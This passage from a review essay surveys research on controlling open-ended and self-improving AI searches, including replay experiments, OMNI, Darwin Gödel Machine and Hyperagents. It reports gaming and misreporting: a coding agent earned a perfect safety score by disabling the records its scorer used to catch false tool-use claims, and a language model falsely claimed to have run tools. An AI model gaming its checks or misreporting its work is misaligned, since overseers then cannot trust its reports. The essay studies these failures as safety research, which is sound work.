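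Sheth and colleagues also ask for more than the research projects that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed in 2020. They want policymakers to require audits of sufficiently capable systems, and they want companies to test their oversight rigorously. These demands concern release, so they need not conflict with the advice of Hughes and colleagues to research safety and open-endedness together. The two groups might disagree over a system that was already useful but whose safety nobody had established. Sheth and colleagues would hold it back, while Hughes and colleagues give no rule for that case.

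### Citations in Clune's later work

Clune has co-written several later papers on open-ended systems that cite the 2020 paper in remarks about safety but do not use its methods or experiments. The earliest is *OMNI* (2023), in which Zhang, Lehman and colleagues use a language model's judgment of what is interesting to choose an agent's next tasks. They write in their opening sentence that more powerful AI could bring tremendous gains if people can solve the problems of AI safety and existential risk. They cite the 2020 paper and three other works for those problems but do not address the problems further.

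Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) discuss safety at greater length in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, as one might expect in a paper about a coding agent that rewrites its own code. They cite the 2020 paper as one of five works on the risks of self-improving AI. They cite Sheth and colleagues, among others, for the more specific worry that repeated changes could make an agent too complicated to oversee. They also warn that an agent might improve its score on a coding benchmark while becoming less safe in ways the benchmark does not measure. This is the specification problem of directed search, even though the system keeps a varied archive of agents as an open-ended search would. It fits Shah's expectation that directed and open-ended search would need similar safety work.

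*Hyperagents* (2026), by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, is more closely connected to the 2020 paper. Its agents can also rewrite the code that produces their successors. The version of 3 November 2026 cites the 2020 paper twice, first on balancing the benefits of AI against the trust people are willing to place in it, and then, alongside work by Sheth and colleagues, to encourage wider discussion. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that safeguards such as isolated test environments may become impractical as self-improving systems grow more capable.

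Zhang and colleagues' experiments also involve a choice between control and creativity, though they do not cite the 2020 paper for it. In the main experiments, the agents cannot change how the system evaluates them or selects parents for the next generation. Zhang and colleagues explain that keeping these rules fixed makes the experiments safer and more stable but limits how far the system can modify itself. They have run preliminary tests in which agents improve the rule for selecting parents, and they suggest letting future agents change the evaluation process too.

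## The research problems the paper set and the evidence so far

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed research that could show how much control the designer of an open-ended search can have. Part of it concerns prediction:

- what breeding, ecology and human institutions such as science teach about controlling a creative process
- how human morality evolved, and how likely that was
- how far copies of the same search drift apart when chance events differ

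Another part concerns steering:

- whether a trained controller can choose the incentives that lead to a given result
- which settings and selection pressures reliably change what a search produces
- how people can guide a search without judging everything in it
- whether a search can find the results people want without ever trying out dangerous ones

They also wanted better ways to understand the agents that a search produces and to check whether agents from a simulation behave the same way in the real world.

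### Breeding and ecology

In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined "replaying life's tape" and argued that human-level intelligence would probably not evolve again. Nobody can run that experiment, but people have intervened in evolution on a smaller scale. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and a long-running fox-farm experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. Interventions in whole ecosystems have often gone worse. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great damage without easing the problem they were brought in to address. Ecoffet and colleagues take this as a reason to be humble about predicting the effects of an intervention.

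The fox and toad examples are less contradictory than they look. A fox breeder inspects each animal and decides which ones reproduce, whereas nobody chooses which toads breed once they are loose. Breeding foxes for tameness is a directed search that starts from something evolution has already produced. It therefore gives some hope that a designer could take an agent out of an open-ended search and tame it afterwards, but it is a poor guide to controlling a search that is still running.

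Security researchers try to disclose software flaws responsibly, and biodefence researchers have to weigh secrecy against the need to inform the public. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest learning from such examples of deliberate restraint in human institutions, but warn that the lessons may not apply to a search run on a computer.

### Replay experiments

Gould's experiment can be run in software. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed running a search for a fixed time, then splitting it into independent copies with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's chance events. If the copies end up alike, chance after the split matters little. A few researchers had already studied the role of chance in evolutionary algorithms, but not to find out how safe or controllable the algorithms are.

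Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, explain how to do this systematically. The method comes from microbiology. Researchers froze samples of an evolving population of *E. coli* bacteria, revived them later, and found that the ability to feed on citrate had become more likely to evolve as the population's history went on. In software, the method has five steps:

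1. Choose an outcome, preferably a rare one, and a population that reached it.
2. Save copies of that population from several points in its history.
3. Restart evolution many times from each copy, with a new random seed each time.
4. Measure the share of replays from each point that reach the outcome.
5. Look for a sudden change in that share, and run more replays around it to find out when the change happened.

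Ferguson and Lalejini call the share of successful replays the population's potentiation. They demonstrated the method on small programs that had to classify a whole number as small (below 1,000), large (above 2,000) or neither. They evolved 1,000 separate populations of 500 programs for 200 generations each. Only three populations produced a full solution, while 529 never solved more than 75% of the training cases. They then restarted each of the three successful populations 100 times from every generation before its solution appeared, for a total of roughly 37,000 further runs.

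In one population, the share of successful replays jumped from 1% to 40% at generation 39, 36 generations before the population succeeded. The best program's score stayed at 75%, so watching the score would not have revealed the change. In another population, the share rose from 5% to 62% at generation 93, while the best score rose only from 75% to 76%. The remaining population got past 75% without becoming more likely to succeed, and its chances sometimes fell substantially as it evolved.

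The safety worry is that a harmful outcome could become likely in the same unnoticed way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents in a simulated ecology start attacking one another at generation 400. The designer runs 200 replays from generation 100, and 4 of them (2%) end in attacks. Of 200 replays from generation 300, 90 (45%) do. Something between those generations made attacks much more likely, even though no agent had attacked yet. If only 3% of replays from generation 200 end in attacks, the change probably came later, and the designer can restart from generation 200 with, say, more food and see whether attacks become rarer. Ferguson and Lalejini call a replay under altered conditions an engineered replay. But if 45% of replays ended in attacks even from generation 1, violence would look more like an attractor than an accident of history. The rules themselves would be the likely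 cause, and going back to an earlier copy would not help.

The method's limits matter more for safety than for problem-solving. It works backwards from an outcome that has already occurred, so it is of little use for a disaster nobody has seen. It also cannot give a live warning, because replaying a population takes longer than letting the original run finish. Even a large number of replays can miss a rare outcome. If an outcome has a 3% chance of occurring in each replay, 100 replays will miss it about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

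Ferguson and Lalejini's populations also had a fixed target, so their experiment was an evolutionary form of directed search. They say that nobody yet knows whether findings from replaying one population hold for others. Replaying a system like POET and measuring safety would come closer to what Ecoffet and colleagues had in mind.

Searches that use a language model to alter programs may be more predictable than older ones because they lose variety, which is an unhelpful way to gain predictability. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models change programs repeatedly, with no selection. In 87% of these chains, over 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Changing the prompt or model affected how quickly the chains converged but did not prevent convergence, while a conventional method of random mutation showed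 no comparable convergence. The study examined only the structure of programs in a small special-purpose language, so it does not show that a capable agent's behaviour would be predictable.

### Choosing incentives and using human judgement

To find out how far a search can be steered, Ecoffet and colleagues suggested training a controller. The controller would receive an exact description of the ideal objective and choose the explicit incentives, for example by deciding which organisms breed in a simulated world. It would be rewarded according to how well the resulting agents met the objective. The experiment would test whether any choice of incentives can produce what people want, leaving aside the problem of writing down what that is. Training the controller would take a lot of computation, because each attempt it learns from requires a whole search. A simpler alternative is to try many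 combinations of settings and look for ones that reliably change the outcome, such as conditions under which agents become cooperative.

People could also steer a search by selecting agents themselves, changing the incentives during a run or stopping an agent that causes trouble. But a search produces far more than anyone can inspect. Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023), in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity*, reduced the work by showing the user only four designs at a time. Their version of MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best design of each type in a grid, bred new designs only from the part of the grid around the user's choice. They tested it on apartment floor plans, using programs instead of human users. It explored less of the grid than ordinary MAP-Elites but found plans closer to the simulated users' tastes. This is a small, measured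 case of giving up variety for control, although the users controlled style rather than safety.

Another way to save human effort is to train a model on a limited number of human judgements and use it in place of people. Ecoffet and colleagues noted that this had worked in reinforcement learning and asked whether it could guide open-ended evolution. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023), Ding, Zhang and colleagues, including Clune and Lehman, used human feedback to learn what should count as a difference between artifacts, which the designer of a novelty search has to define by hand. Their method did better than ways of learning differences without human help, and made the output of an image generator more varied. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar method for MAP-Elites and reports results that were more diverse by human standards. Both methods brought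 human preferences into the search, but these preferences concerned variety, and a model of what people find different may not recognize what is dangerous.

### OMNI's model of interestingness

In *OMNI*, Zhang and colleagues used a language model that had already learned from human writing instead of collecting new human feedback. They argue that hand-written formulas for novelty or interest tend to fail because a system can satisfy them with trivial variations. For example, an agent could rearrange cutlery forever and keep learning something. So they gave the language model a list of what the agent could already do and asked it which further tasks people would find interesting. They call a language model used this way a model of interestingness.

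OMNI first gives each task a weight based on how quickly the agent's success rate on it is changing, which favours tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. It then multiplies the weight of any task that the language model classifies as boring by 0.001. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks, such as making a tool, with 90 boring ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

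| How the agent's tasks were chosen | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the model of interestingness | 82 | 14 |

These are medians over ten runs. The language model did almost as well as a version in which the researchers supplied the right answers. It therefore gave the designer real influence over the search, at least when the line between interesting and boring was fairly obvious. But an interesting task can also be dangerous. A new way to make a poison might interest people more than another way to collect wood, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the model would avoid such tasks.

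In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) extended the idea by having a language model write the code for each task's environment. After the model proposes a task and writes its environment, a further check compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it adds nothing interesting. An agent trains only on tasks that pass this check. A designer could use the same step to discard dangerous tasks, if the model could recognize the danger from the description and code.

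### Selective discovery

Discarding a task before training is close to what Ecoffet and colleagues call selective discovery, finding good results without evaluating catastrophic ones. A bad controller may break a robot on its first trial, so rejecting the controller afterwards is too late. Selective discovery is hard because an ordinary search tests candidates to determine what they do. Avoiding dangerous candidates requires predicting their behaviour from information already available.

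They proposed testing this with a version of MAP-Elites in which the researcher lists some cells to fill with high-scoring results and others that are forbidden. The algorithm would have to choose which designs to reproduce so that the wanted cells filled up while no high-scoring result ever appeared in a forbidden one. It might use the meaning of the categories, for instance by avoiding designs that resemble a forbidden kind. They suggested a simpler test for novelty search, in which the algorithm must find as many different robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall.

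Both tests would measure how much safety restrictions limit the search, because a researcher could compare what it finds with and without the forbidden list. They would also show how often the search passes through forbidden results on the way to a good one. Both tests appear to be untried. A brief search of preprints found no attempt at either, and the nearest match, *Guided Safe Shooting* (2022), is about reinforcement learning with safety constraints.

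### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

There is more evidence on systems that combine an open-ended style of exploration with a fixed score. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues started with one simple coding agent, a program that uses an existing language model to write and edit code. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent examines records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and rewrites its code to include it. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

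After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent did worse than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent could build only on the latest working version, the system did worse on both benchmarks.

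Zhang and colleagues also ran the system for 150 steps on a safety problem. The language model sometimes produced false claims that it had used a tool, such as a program for running tests. The researchers scored agents from 0 to 2 on how well they prevented this. One agent reached 1.67 legitimately, by detecting and removing false claims. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two changes to its code, but it had disabled the records that the scoring method needed to catch false claims, without solving the problem. Such objective hacking occurred even though the researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and it was more common when they did not hide it.

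The experiment clearly shows that a search can defeat its designers' measure of safety, but it does not show the special difficulty that Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to open-ended search. The designers stated a target and the system optimized it, which is the specification problem familiar from reinforcement learning. Testing the argument about indirectness would require a system without a fixed score.

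In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues went further and let each agent rewrite the part of itself that proposes improvements. They tried the system on two jobs at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. They ran each version five times for 100 steps and tested the best agents on new tasks. The table gives median scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

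| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| No archive of earlier agents | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| No changes to the part that proposes improvements | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

The gap on paper review exaggerates the benefit of exploration. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The robot results are better evidence, and the archive made a large difference there too.

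The rules for scoring agents and choosing parents stayed fixed, partly for safety, so the results show that exploration can bring large gains while people control the scoring. The experiments did not measure how much more the system might have achieved without that control. Fixed scoring also did not rule out objective hacking. Zhang and colleagues kept the final test tasks away from the agents, but acknowledge that agents could still game the scores they received during training.

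### Understanding agents and moving them to the real world

Designers who cannot fully predict or steer a search can still try to examine what it produces. Interpretability research aims to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour, but Ecoffet and colleagues pointed out that its methods often need much manual work and suit only particular kinds of network. An open-ended search might produce a new kind, much as evolution produced brains, which neuroscientists still cannot fully explain. They therefore wanted methods that could automatically work out how an unfamiliar kind of network functions. As a first step, they wanted existing methods tested on agents from current searches.

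Two leading research teams have since moved away from trying to explain networks completely, even networks that people designed. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe their Google DeepMind team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at the AI company Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what they write. Anthropic's team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. These could be useful without a complete explanation of the network, but a search that kept inventing new kinds of network would need monitors that could keep up.

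Current self-improving agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents are easier to examine in one respect, because they change ordinary program code, which people can read, and not the underlying language model. That advantage would shrink if agents began to retrain the model, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as a future step in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

The remaining problem is how agents behave outside the simulation they were trained in. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues considered open-ended search on physical robots too expensive to be practical, and expected many near-term failures to come from differences between simulation and reality. As a cheap substitute for real-world trials, they suggested training agents in a rough simulation and testing them in a more accurate one. With POET, a researcher could change some physical constants or rebuild the obstacle courses in a more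 realistic simulator.

Much of the later work still takes place in simulation, including the robot experiments in *OMNI-EPIC* and *Hyperagents*. For coding agents, the step comparable to leaving simulation is moving to different models and tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of the problems, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. This is good evidence that the coding improvements carried over. The researchers did not run a similar test on the agent that had learned to remove false claims.
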